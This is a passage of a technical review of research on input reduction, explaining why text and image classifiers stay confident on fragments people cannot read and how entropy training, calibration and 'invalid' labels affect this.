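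Nguyen and colleagues offer a related explanation. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs among its labels, and each label's region can be much larger than the part occupied by training examples. The classifier is highly confident about an input deep inside a region, even if the input looks like nothing in the training data. Many of their fooling images did contain something typical of the predicted class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Some repeated the same element, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence slightly. For those images, accumulated evidence seems to explain the confidence at least as well as distance from the region's boundary does.

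Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned the idea into a theorem. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input, plus constants. Now multiply an input by a larger and larger number α:

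1. From some point on, the input stays inside a single region that extends to infinity.
2. In that region every label's score changes at a constant rate as α grows.
3. Unless two labels tie for the fastest rate, the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit.
4. Softmax then pushes the confidence towards one.

The result holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two labels' scores depend on the input in exactly the same way. Hein and colleagues checked it by scaling up noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for MNIST to 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They note that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum.

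The theorem applies even less to text. Each remaining word keeps its original embedding, and there are only finitely many texts of any given length, so deleting words can't send the input off to infinity. In a model that adds up embeddings, deleting words usually moves the total towards zero, while the theorem is about inputs moving away from zero. In a model that averages them, a fragment can produce a somewhat larger vector. If ten embeddings of equal length pointed in unrelated directions, their average would be about a third as long as each of them. Cutting the text to one word would then make the vector roughly three times as long, and no further deletion could lengthen it. The theorem also doesn't cover LSTMs or attention, whose internal functions are curved. "Did" is an out-of-distribution question, but it is not far from the training data in the theorem's sense.

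Feng and colleagues note that their fragments, unlike noise images, lie close to valid inputs, which makes them adversarial examples as well. That description fits the question without "Broncos" better than it fits the single word "did".

Even inputs far from the training data do not generally produce high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed increasingly from the training data. As the difference grew, the predictions moved towards the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in the training data. This held for images and for DistilBERT on Amazon reviews, their one text dataset. In the image networks they examined more closely, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the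 later layers, so constants inside the network largely determined the output.

Hein and colleagues' results agree with this. Their normally trained networks were less confident on noise than on real test images for all four datasets. Average confidence was 0.463 on noise and 0.991 on test images for MNIST, and 0.825 and 0.949 for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues may have seen much higher confidence on MNIST partly because their noise included values that no image can have.

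SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a classifier that followed this pattern would have a confidence of about a third on a meaningless hypothesis. BiMPM was far more confident than that on its fragments. The fragments may not be unusual enough for the pattern to apply, or input reduction may find exceptions to it. Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs as one such exception.

### The text that stays whole

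In the paired tasks, the model always sees the fragment alongside another input. The paragraph about the Super Bowl teams mentions a "practice facility" for the Panthers and describes the Broncos as having "practiced at" Stanford University. The question "Where did practice Super ?" matches the wording about the Broncos more closely, so even a careful reader might lean towards Stanford. Stanford is not an absurd guess, though a confidence of 0.84 is too high for it.

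The uncut text may be enough for the model to answer some questions, in which case it would give the same answer to an empty question, but this cannot be true of every question. SQuAD usually has several questions with different answers about each paragraph. The Document Reader can give only one answer to "did" about the Tesla paragraph, so any question with a different answer must keep at least one other word. The argument is even stronger for SNLI, because its writers composed one hypothesis for each of the three labels for every premise. The premise alone cannot indicate the label, so a model that predicts all three labels correctly must use the hypothesis to tell them apart.

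The paragraph can still narrow the answer down to so few candidates that one word is enough to choose among them. If this explains the model's confidence, then in tasks without a second input, models should need longer fragments or be less confident. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis and Quizbowl, which suggests that a second input is not necessary, but without figures we can't tell how much it helps.

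Running the Document Reader with empty questions would show how often the paragraph alone determines the answer, but Feng and colleagues do not report such a test.

### The best of many tries

The remaining explanation concerns the procedure more than the model. Input reduction uses the model's predictions to choose a fragment, rather than picking one at random. Feng and colleagues do not discuss how much this selection could explain by itself, but a simple count gives a rough idea.

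A ten-word text has 1,022 shorter fragments. Reducing it to one word with exact leave-one-out tests 54 of them: ten deletions, then nine, and so on down to two. Beam search tests more. At each step, the procedure keeps the candidate on which the model is most confident in the original label. If the confidences of ten candidates were drawn evenly at random between a third and one, they would average 0.67, but the highest of the ten would average 0.94. So a model could be moderately unsure about most fragments and still look very sure about the selected ones.

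A label can also survive by chance, because the procedure tries every possible deletion and continues if at least one keeps the original label. Suppose a classifier picked one of three labels at random for every fragment. The procedure could continue 98% of the time with ten words left, and 56% of the time with two words left. A ten-word text would shrink to about 3.6 words on average, and to a single word in about 22% of cases.

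These figures are idealized, since real models tend to give similar fragments the same label. They also don't explain all of the 2018 results. BiMPM's fragments were much shorter, averaging 1.50 words, although SNLI's hypotheses often start with fewer than ten words. On SQuAD, the model must keep predicting the exact same answer span, and the odds of that are far worse than one in three. If each deletion had a 5% chance of keeping the answer by luck, the procedure would fail at the first step 60% of the time on a ten-word question.

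Experiments with images show directly how a search can find inputs that a network classifies with high confidence. When Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the most confidently classified image, the average confidence of their normally trained networks rose to 1.000 on all four datasets, compared with 0.463 for plain noise on MNIST. The search of Nguyen and colleagues was less successful on ImageNet. When it changed pixels independently, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, but it still found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. To someone who saw only those images, the network would seem to be sure about noise in general.

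A control for this would delete random words from each text until the fragment is as short as the one from input reduction, then record how often the model keeps its label and with what confidence. If the model kept its label nearly as often and with similar confidence, it would be sure about fragments in general. If the results were much weaker, the confident fragments would be rare exceptions that input reduction finds by searching. Feng and colleagues created random fragments of matching length, but they report only what people thought of them, not what the models predicted. They also fine-tuned their models to be unsure about random fragments, and this did not make the reduced inputs any longer. That would make sense if the models were already fairly unsure about random fragments, but it is indirect evidence.

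Luck with one network cannot be the whole explanation either. A second network usually gave BiMPM's fragments the same label, although nobody had selected them for that network, so many must contain something both networks had learned to associate with the label.

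## Are the fragments dataset accidents or useful signals?

A second network agreed with BiMPM on 81.3% of its SNLI fragments. Both networks may have learned an annotation artefact, an accidental cue left by the way a dataset was written or labelled. If SNLI's writers often contradicted a premise by claiming that somebody was asleep, any network trained on SNLI could learn that "sleeping" predicts a contradiction, whatever the premise. Or the fragments could carry information that is useful well beyond one dataset, even though people can't understand it.

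The 81.3% fits both readings, because both networks learned from SNLI and would have picked up the same artefacts. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI's hypotheses contain enough artefacts to train a model without the premises, though they don't consider this the main cause of the fragments. A better test would use a second model trained for the same task on different data. An artefact of one dataset should have little effect on that model's predictions, while a generally useful signal should still work.

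### Fragments from six datasets

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, ran this test on six datasets. Every answer is a stretch of the accompanying text, but the questions come from different sources and the texts range from Wikipedia to news articles and web snippets. The researchers mainly used BERT and XLNet, two transformers trained on large amounts of general text before they are trained to answer questions. They shortened only the question, and for each fragment they made a random one of the same length from the same question.

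| Dataset | Source of the questions | Average length, full question | BERT fragment | XLNet fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | crowd workers | 11.54 | 2.32 | 2.65 |
| HotpotQA | crowd workers | 18.96 | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| NewsQA | crowd workers | 7.59 | 2.08 | 1.80 |
| Natural Questions | search logs | 9.17 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 15.68 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| SearchQA | the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 17.43 | 1.81 | 1.05 |

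Pretraining barely changes fragment length. In the same study, the older DrQA network's SQuAD fragments averaged 2.04 tokens, only slightly shorter than BERT's. BERT was also more confident on the fragment than on the full question for 85% of the SQuAD questions, which is evidence about individual questions that the 2018 study lacked.

Longpre and colleagues use these results to argue that poor calibration is not the cause. Earlier work had found pretrained transformers such as BERT better calibrated than older models, even on unfamiliar data, so if poor calibration were the cause, BERT should have produced longer and more readable fragments. But that work tested complete texts from unfamiliar sources, and a model can be well calibrated on those and still overconfident on two-word questions. The search also favours fragments on which the model is confident, which must account for some of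 the 85%.

### How similar are the fragments?

To find out whether different models keep the same words, Longpre and colleagues use a version of Jaccard similarity that takes account of repeated words:

overlap(X, Y) = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ max(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

The sums run over every distinct token in either fragment, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ count how many times token i occurs in each. Feng and colleagues reduced a question about the 2008 recession to "is the risk the". Suppose another model reduced it to "the risk ?". The word "the" occurs twice in one fragment and once in the other, so it adds 1 to the upper sum and 2 to the lower one. "Risk" adds 1 to both. "Is" and "?" each add 0 to the upper sum and 1 to the lower one. The overlap is 2/5, or 40%.

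These are the results for SQuAD questions:

| Difference between the two models | Overlap (%) | Random baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 57.1 | 13.8 |
| BERT or DrQA | 32.1 | 12.6–13.0 |
| BERT or XLNet | 29.8 | 12.6–14.2 |
| DrQA or XLNet | 26.0 | 13.0–14.2 |
| SQuAD or another training set (BERT, average of five) | 35.0 | 12.8 |

The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Models that differed only in their seed produced exactly the same fragment for 33.6% of the questions, while pairs of random fragments matched for 0.9%. The fragments are therefore not an accident of one training run. But neither this agreement nor the comparisons between architectures are evidence against dataset artefacts, because all these models learned from SQuAD.

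The last row is more informative. Fragments from BERT models not trained on SQuAD overlapped with the SQuAD model's fragments about as much as those from a different architecture trained on SQuAD. If the fragments depended entirely on SQuAD's peculiarities, this overlap should have been close to the random baseline. It varied a lot depending on the training dataset, from 41.1% for NewsQA to 23.4% for SearchQA.

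The overlap beat the random baseline in every case for BERT and in all but one for XLNet, although Longpre and colleagues write that it did so in all cases. Their full results show that on SearchQA questions, the SQuAD-trained XLNet model reached 22.7% against a baseline of 26.3%. Overlap can also come from shared tendencies that have little to do with the answer. The most common tokens in the SQuAD fragments were "what", "?", "who", "how" and "when", and two models that both tend to keep the question mark will beat a random choice of words.

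### Do they work for models trained elsewhere?

Two models could keep different words and still be able to answer from each other's fragments. To test this, Longpre and colleagues used a BERT model trained on each dataset to shorten 2,000 of its questions, then gave the fragments to BERT models trained on the other datasets. The table shows the F1 scores for the SQuAD questions. Its last column gives the share of the F1 gap between random fragments and full questions that the shortened questions close.

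| Model trained on | Full question | Reduced | Random | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 78.16 | 61.32 | 22.78 | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 75.28 | 55.15 | 23.28 | 61% |
| HotpotQA | 71.52 | 49.52 | 21.09 | 56% |
| TriviaQA | 54.64 | 34.25 | 15.21 | 48% |
| SearchQA | 40.25 | 24.84 | 11.92 | 46% |

Across all pairs of datasets, the fragments closed 46.6% of the gap on average.

The random fragments also provide most of the control missing from the 2018 experiments. The SQuAD model scored 87.74 on full questions and, by construction, the same on its own fragments, but only 26.42 on random ones. Most two-word fragments of a question do not preserve BERT's answer, so input reduction finds exceptions. The transfer results show that these exceptions are not specific to the SQuAD model, because the search for them did not use the NewsQA model.

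The fragments helped people less than they helped models. In a grading task with 100 SQuAD examples, people scored an F1 of 91.2 on full questions, 41.6 on BERT's fragments, 37.6 on XLNet's and 26.5 on random ones. For people, BERT's fragments closed 23% of the gap between random fragments and full questions, about half as much as for the least successful model in the table. This comparison is rough because the samples differ.

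Longpre and colleagues also conclude that fragments from pretrained models are no more readable than DrQA's. They compare exact-match scores of 32.0 for BERT and 26.0 for XLNet with a score of 31.7 from the 2018 study, but the 31.7 is an F1 score. BERT's and XLNet's fragments score somewhat higher by F1, but different people did the grading, and the 2018 group also scored lower on full questions. The pretrained models' fragments may or may not be slightly more readable than DrQA's, but most of them are still hard to use.

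### What the models might have in common

Longpre and colleagues infer from the transfer that artefacts of a particular dataset do not explain the fragments, and that the fragments may relate "at least in part, to useful and transferable signals". The results are evidence against dataset-specific artefacts, but they are weaker evidence for useful signals, because models trained on different datasets can have other things in common.

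One explanation is that models tend to pick the same answer from a text whatever the question. Longpre and colleagues report that the most common SQuAD fragment was the empty string, at 40%. An empty question carries no signal, so if two models still agree on the answer, they must be treating the same names or dates in the paragraph as likely answers. They could have learned to do this from the habits of question writers.

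But the 40% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The random fragments were supposed to have the same lengths, so they would also be empty for 40% of the questions. The model would give its usual answers to those questions, and at its usual accuracy they alone would earn it about 35 points of F1, more than the 26.42 it scored on all the random fragments. Two sets of random fragments would also match far more often than 0.9% of the time. Perhaps the random fragments always kept at least one word, or the 40% describes a different set.

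Scores on random fragments are a steadier measure of how much the accompanying text contributes. Given about two random words of the question, BERT kept 24% of its normal F1 on HotpotQA, 30% on SQuAD and 59% on SearchQA. So the accompanying text largely determines the answer on SearchQA, but much less so on SQuAD. The transfer on SQuAD is measured against this random baseline, so the accompanying paragraph probably doesn't explain all of it.

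The datasets may also share their biases. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested five known shortcuts in question answering, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. It split SQuAD's validation questions into those that a shortcut can solve and those that it can't, and measured how much accuracy a model lost on the second group. A model trained on SQuAD lost 3.17% on average. Models trained on other datasets had learned SQuAD's shortcuts without seeing SQuAD. Those trained on NewsQA and Natural Questions lost almost the same amount, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost 15.28% and 16.21%.

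This matters for Longpre and colleagues' results because the study covers five of their six training sets. A cue that transfers between these datasets can still be a shortcut, but that doesn't mean these particular shortcuts produce the fragments. If they did, one might expect the TriviaQA and SearchQA models, which rely on them most, to gain the most from SQuAD fragments, but they gained the least. This is only a weak objection because the two studies used different models, so the shared-bias explanation remains possible but unproven.

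All the BERT models also started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining, rather than the six datasets, may make them react to odd questions in the same way. Shared weights can't be the full explanation, because DrQA did not use those weights and its fragments overlapped with BERT's slightly more than XLNet's did.

In one published example, a fragment is both useful and a shortcut. When the question "What's the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema?" was reduced to "news", the model still answered "Classic", and its confidence fell from 0.57 to 0.51. The paragraph mentions "the restored Classic" right beside the phrase "last surviving news cinema". Choosing a name near the question's words works here and will work on many questions in every dataset of this type, but it goes wrong when a paragraph contains two candidates, as with the Broncos and the Panthers. Artefacts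 and useful signals therefore partly overlap, since a cue can generalise across six datasets and still fall short of answering the question.

### Five per cent of an image

Experiments on images raise the same problem. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the deletion method from the beer-review study to image classifiers. They define overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they masked the least important pixels one by one until 5% were left. The networks classified the remaining pixels about as accurately as whole images, and their average confidence rose by 0.012 to 0.035.

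Four people who tried to classify 100 such fragments were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. People classify whole CIFAR-10 images with about 94% accuracy.

Unlike the text fragments, these pixels were of little use to other networks. One ResNet18 network classified images with 94.8% accuracy from its own 5% subsets of pixels, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. ResNet20 and VGG16, two other designs, reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Pixels may transfer worse than words because a single pixel has no fixed meaning, while "news" has much the same meaning for any model of English.

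Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the remaining pixels of the training images and tested them on the remaining pixels of the test images.

| Network | Trained and tested on full images (%) | Trained and tested on selected 5% (%) | Trained and tested on random 5% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 92.60 | 53.66 |

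They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, which a classifier can learn and apply to new images. On this view, overconfidence alone does not explain the result, since a new network could not learn from meaningless pixels. A similar experiment on ImageNet kept 10% of the pixels and reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for a standard network on whole images.

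Another explanation is that the pixels one network selects reveal its prediction, and a second network trained on them learns to read that prediction. Carter and colleagues' own results support this. ResNet20 reached 94.88% accuracy when trained on pixels that ResNet18 had selected, compared with 92.52% when trained on whole images, yet losing 95% of a picture should not make a network better at recognising it. ResNet18 trained on ResNet20's pixels reached only 92.53%, well below its usual 95.17%. In both cases the new network did about as well as the one that had selected the pixels, as we would expect if it were reading that network's predictions.

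Selection can do this because the first network sees the whole image and keeps the pixels that best support its predicted class. Other work confirms that such leaks are possible:

- *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a selector trained together with a classifier can pass on the label by keeping a single feature, provided there are at least as many features as classes. It could keep the first pixel for aeroplanes, the second for cars, and so on.
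- *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a retrained classifier can infer the class from the shape of the mask alone.
- *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) reports that masks from standard importance scores also carried information into retrained models, though not on every dataset.

If the pixels kept by Carter and colleagues' selection method tend to sit in different places for different predicted classes, a network with 50,000 training images can learn the pattern. The pattern need not be as simple as one pixel per class, which the method would not produce because nobody trained it to encode the class. Training a network on the masks alone, with every kept pixel painted the same colour, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the pixels' positions.

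The figure for random pixels avoids the problem, because the pixels were chosen without regard to the image. An accuracy of about 50% means that randomly chosen pixels contain a good deal of information that a network can learn to use. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped their human participants, since a patch of blue makes an aeroplane, a ship or a bird more likely. But networks trained on whole images scored only 10% on random pixels, no better than guessing.

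Some of the ImageNet examples look like ordinary dataset artefacts. The network recognised a pizza mostly from the plate and the table, a giant panda partly from bamboo, and a traffic light from pixels of sky. People can understand why these backgrounds predict the label in a collection of photographs and why they would mislead a classifier elsewhere.

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies and measured whether the network then needed more pixels to stay confident. Combining several networks into an ensemble increased the number, as expected when one set of pixels has to keep several networks confident at once. It also raised ResNet18's accuracy from 95.17% to 96.07%. Input dropout, which blanks out a random fifth of the pixels in training and testing, had a similar effect on the number of pixels. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy by about one point on normal images but raised it by five points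 on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. Calibration, which adjusts the networks' confidence, helped much less: the remaining sets of pixels were slightly larger but still meaningless. Carter and colleagues don't regard any of these methods as a substitute for better training data.

### Features or bugs?

Longpre and colleagues relate their results to an argument about images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Training rewards a classifier for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. A tiny change to the image can reverse some of these patterns. An adversarial example would then fool a network because it alters features that predict the label on normal images.

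In their main experiment, they altered images very slightly so that a network misclassified them, for example mistaking dogs for cats, and then labeled each image with the mistaken class. To a person, every label looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified normal test images far better than chance, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for unaltered images.

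Critics questioned how widely this applies. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks, and a new network learned nothing useful from them. So some adversarial examples are faults of one model, even if others reflect real features. Wallace (2019), one of the researchers behind input reduction, offered a different explanation in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. He showed that a new network can learn a task from another network's mistakes even without adversarial changes, because the wrong labels still reveal how the first network processes the images. Similarly, the new network trained on Carter and colleagues' pixels may be copying the old one.

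Many text fragments look like features by Nakkiran's standard because they also work for other models. Most of the image fragments don't, so they look more like bugs. Wallace's objection doesn't apply to the transfer of text fragments, because the second model never trained on the first model's output. But the fragments could still transfer because the models share a fault.

### Text that people struggle to read

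The fragments can be useful signals only if models can get meaning from text that people find unreadable. Recent experiments show that large language models can do this, at least when the text contains meaning.

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewrote short passages as strings of jumbled words, symbols and foreign fragments, then asked ordinary questions about them. Five models that weren't used in the rewriting correctly answered 80% of the questions about invented people and things, compared with 98% for the normal passages. They solved 54% of simple arithmetic problems in rewritten form, compared with 88% in normal form.

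Much of this comes from finding the keywords. The strings still contained many of the original words, and when Duan and colleagues deleted tokens one at a time, those words generally had the largest effect. Attempts to exclude the original words gave much worse results. The strings look like gibberish mainly because of the noise around the useful words. With that noise removed, one string reads "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", which a person can understand. Word order isn't essential, since a simpler version with shuffled words and inserted symbols still led to correct answers on 54% of the first set of questions.

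In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents for another model without regard for human readers. The compressed texts mix abbreviations, emoji, logical symbols and words from several languages. In one test, the compressed text kept 99.5% of the meaning, measured by answers to questions, at 27.9% of the original length. In a small comparison using 10 passages and 30 questions, university students did worse on the compressed text than on the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

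Models can read shorthand written by other models. On one reading test, Claude scored 94.39% from GPT-5.4's shorthand and 94.86% from the original text. Kimi scored 68.69% from its own shorthand but 89.25% from GPT-5.4's. Scores depended heavily on which model wrote the shorthand, presumably because some models left out more than others.

So people's inability to use a fragment doesn't prove that it contains nothing, because it may only be unfamiliar, like a shorthand they never learned. But Duan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues deliberately preserved the meaning of the original, while input reduction preserves only the model's answer. Once input reduction removes "Broncos", even someone skilled at reading strange text can't tell which team the question was about.

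## Can training make models unsure about fragments?

Without "Broncos", the Super Bowl question has two equally good answers, so a model that used every word would split its probability between them. The Document Reader instead stays about as sure of Stanford as it was before. The easiest fix would be to adjust a trained model's confidence without retraining it, but this can't work for fragments.

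### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues recommend dividing a model's scores by a single number T, the temperature, before softmax. They choose T on held-out examples so that confidence matches accuracy. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79. At a temperature of 2, they become 1, 0 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.58, but the predicted label stays the same.

Temperature scaling can correct a model that is too confident on average. But if a full hypothesis and its one-word fragment both have scores of 2, 0 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers both confidences from 0.79 to 0.58, and no temperature can lower one without the other. Feng and colleagues reject the method because it fits the whole distribution of confidences and doesn't target particular inputs such as fragments.

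With two labels, temperature has no effect on input reduction. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)), where g is the gap between the two scores, so a larger gap means higher confidence at any temperature. Exact leave-one-out therefore deletes the same words in the same order and stops at the same fragment. With more labels, temperature can slightly change the order of deletion, but it doesn't change the label the model gives a text.

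### Training on the fragments themselves

Feng and colleagues instead retrained their models to spread probability across the labels when the input is a fragment. They measured the spread by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the labels. With three labels, entropy peaks at 1.10, when each label has a probability of one third. Pre-softmax scores of 2, 0 and 0 give an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11.

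The retrained model should maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

The first sum is the usual maximum-likelihood objective, over training examples x with correct labels y. The second runs over the reduced inputs x̃, and λ sets how much they count (0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI, 0.0001 for VQA). In practice:

1. Train a model as usual.
2. Run input reduction with beam search on every training example. If the search finds several fragments of the same shortest length, keep them all.
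3. Update the model on two batches of ordinary examples to increase the first sum, then on two batches of randomly drawn fragments to increase the second, and keep alternating.
4. Run input reduction again on the validation examples, using the new model.

The last step makes this a fairly demanding test, because the search gets a fresh chance to find fragments that keep the label.

The training hardly changed accuracy on complete inputs, which rose by 0.62 points on SQuAD and 0.01 on SNLI, and fell by 0.07 on VQA. The average fragment grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", with a confidence of 0.52 instead of 0.91. The hypothesis about two men dancing now shrank to "two man dancing" instead of "dancing". Confidence was about the same (0.717, against 0.706 before),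 but the longer fragment justifies it because the premise describes a man and a woman.

Feng and colleagues then repeated their tests with human readers:

| Task | Human accuracy on new fragments (%) | Change from old fragments (points) | Prefer reduced to random (%) | Change from old fragments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 51.61 | +19.89 | 62.75 | +9.05 |
| SNLI, entailment | 32.37 | +4.71 | 50.62 | +8.31 |
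| SNLI, neutral | 50.50 | −2.16 | 58.94 | +8.30 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 63.90 | +3.30 | 56.92 | +7.05 |
| VQA | 51.85 | +11.25 | 61.88 | +0.28 |

The improvement on SQuAD is large, though people still scored 29 points lower than with the full questions. On SNLI, accuracy changed by less than five points on each label and fell on one. These changes could easily be noise in a sample of this size.

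Some of the gain must come from having more words to read. The preference test controls for length, because the random versions were as long as the new fragments. On SQuAD, people preferred the model's fragments more clearly than before, so the choice of words probably improved too. On VQA, the preference didn't change, so the extra length may explain the whole gain.

As a control, training on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths improved neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced inputs. Input reduction finds the fragments on which a model is wrongly confident, so training on those fragments has more effect.

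The retrained models might have learned which words a question needs, or only to be unsure about any very short question. Testing them on a short but complete question, such as "Who won?" about a report of a single match, would help distinguish these possibilities, but the published tests use only ordinary inputs and fragments.

### Does the model get better at the task?

If fragments come from bad habits, a model that unlearns those habits should do better on unfamiliar data. Longpre and colleagues tested this with BERT. They applied the entropy penalty from the start of training on each question-answering dataset, using equal numbers of complete and reduced questions. Feng and colleagues had applied it only to models that were already trained. The fragments again became longer, and the F1 score of people answering from the SQuAD fragments rose from 41.6 to 60.7. The penalty therefore makes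 a pretrained transformer's fragments more readable too.

Longpre and colleagues then compared each model with a normally trained one on its own dataset, on twelve datasets from other sources, and on Adversarial SQuAD. Adversarial SQuAD adds a sentence to each paragraph, and that sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The table gives the change in F1, with 95% confidence intervals for the twelve datasets from other sources.

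| Training set | Own dataset | Other datasets | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −0.8 | −1.5 ± 2.3 | +3.1 |
| HotpotQA | +0.6 | −0.6 ± 1.2 | +1.0 |
| NewsQA | −0.9 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Natural Questions | +0.9 | −2.9 ± 3.5 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.6 | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −1.1 |
| SearchQA | −0.5 | −5.9 ± 2.9 | −4.0 |
| Average | −0.2 | −2.7 ± 1.1 | −0.6 |

On unfamiliar data, the penalty did not help, and it clearly hurt the models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA. For three of the six training sets, the interval includes zero. Some adversarial results improved and others worsened, and none have intervals, so their average of −0.6 means little.

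The reason SearchQA suffers most is unknown, but a stray word from the question, together with the web snippets, is often enough to find the answer. Training a model to be unsure in such cases could teach it to ignore evidence it needs elsewhere.

The two experiments suggest that entropy training makes fragments longer and easier to read with little loss of performance on familiar data, but a model with readable fragments isn't necessarily better at answering questions. Fragment length is therefore a poor measure of a model's quality. Longpre and colleagues advise researchers to confirm that a strange cue fails on other datasets before training a model to ignore it.

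### Word salad

Deletion is only one way to ruin a text. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) ruined texts in nine ways and gave them to RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained version of BERT. The tasks were textual entailment (SNLI and the similar dataset MNLI), paraphrase detection and sentiment classification.

Four of the transformations scramble word order. They sort the words alphabetically, reverse them, shuffle them, or replace one text of a pair with the sorted words of the other. Another four use gradient importance:

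- delete the least important half of the words;
- overwrite that half with copies of an important word;
- overwrite it with random words;
- replace one text of a pair with the most important word of the other.

For the ninth, a translation system that had seen only examples of one label generated ungrammatical text full of that label's typical phrases.

Crowd workers judged 85.79% of the texts with deleted words to be incomprehensible, compared with 7.83% of the untouched ones. RoBERTa still gave the shortened texts their original label 69.4% of the time on MNLI, where chance is a third, and 82.5% on sentiment, where chance is a half. Its average confidence was 94% on MNLI and 99% on sentiment.

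These figures fill a gap in the evidence from input reduction, which keeps only fragments that preserve the label. Gupta and colleagues deleted half the words at once and counted how many labels stayed the same. Their method still made labels more likely to stay the same, because it kept the words most important to the model's prediction.

They also tested whether better calibration helps, using temperature scaling and two changes to training. Label smoothing trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty in the correct label, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. All three lowered the expected calibration error on MNLI, from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09. None of them much changed how often labels stayed the same. For scrambled texts, the rate was 82.35% before calibration and between 80.39% and 81.85% after.

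Gupta and colleagues conclude that calibration doesn't improve the response to invalid text, but their test couldn't show much about confidence. They counted how many predicted labels stayed the same, and temperature scaling never changes a label, so the small differences they report for it must have some other source. A model could have become much less confident on word salad without changing any predictions, and their test wouldn't have detected it.

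Training on invalid texts worked far better. Gupta and colleagues took half of the training examples and ruined each one in all nine ways. In one version, they trained the model to make high-entropy predictions on these texts, much as Feng and colleagues had done, and it then gave ruined texts their original labels only about 35% of the time. In the other, they added a new label, "invalid", and the model recognised between 95% and 99.8% of the invalid texts, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy on valid texts fell by 1.9 points on MNLI, 1.3 on sentiment, and less than one on the other three datasets.

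Those rates are for kinds of damage the model had seen in training. When Gupta and colleagues trained models on a single kind, most failed to recognise deletions. A model trained on shuffled texts caught 33% of the texts with deleted words, and one trained on sorted copies caught fewer than 1%. Training only on deletions worked much better for recognising other kinds of damage. That model caught between 83% and 99% of seven other kinds, but only 42% of the machine-generated texts. Perhaps a text with missing words looks more like normal text than a shuffled one does, so a model has to learn more about complete sentences to spot it.

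A text that has lost half its words is easier to recognize as invalid than "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ?", which has lost one. Gupta and colleagues also didn't run input reduction against the models trained with the "invalid" label. A search might still find fragments that these models accept, just as Nguyen and colleagues still found images that fooled their digit classifiers after adding a label for fooling images.

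### A "no answer" option

In question answering, the equivalent of the extra label is an option to give no answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD. Crowd workers wrote these questions about SQuAD's existing paragraphs and made sure that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For instance, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The paragraph doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but a careless reader might choose the Act.

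The tested models estimate the probability that a question is unanswerable and abstain if it exceeds a threshold. The best one reached an F1 of 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a system that always abstains. Later models surpassed the human score. Unanswerable questions generated by a program were much easier to detect, and the best scores were at least 15.4 points higher when the tests used them.

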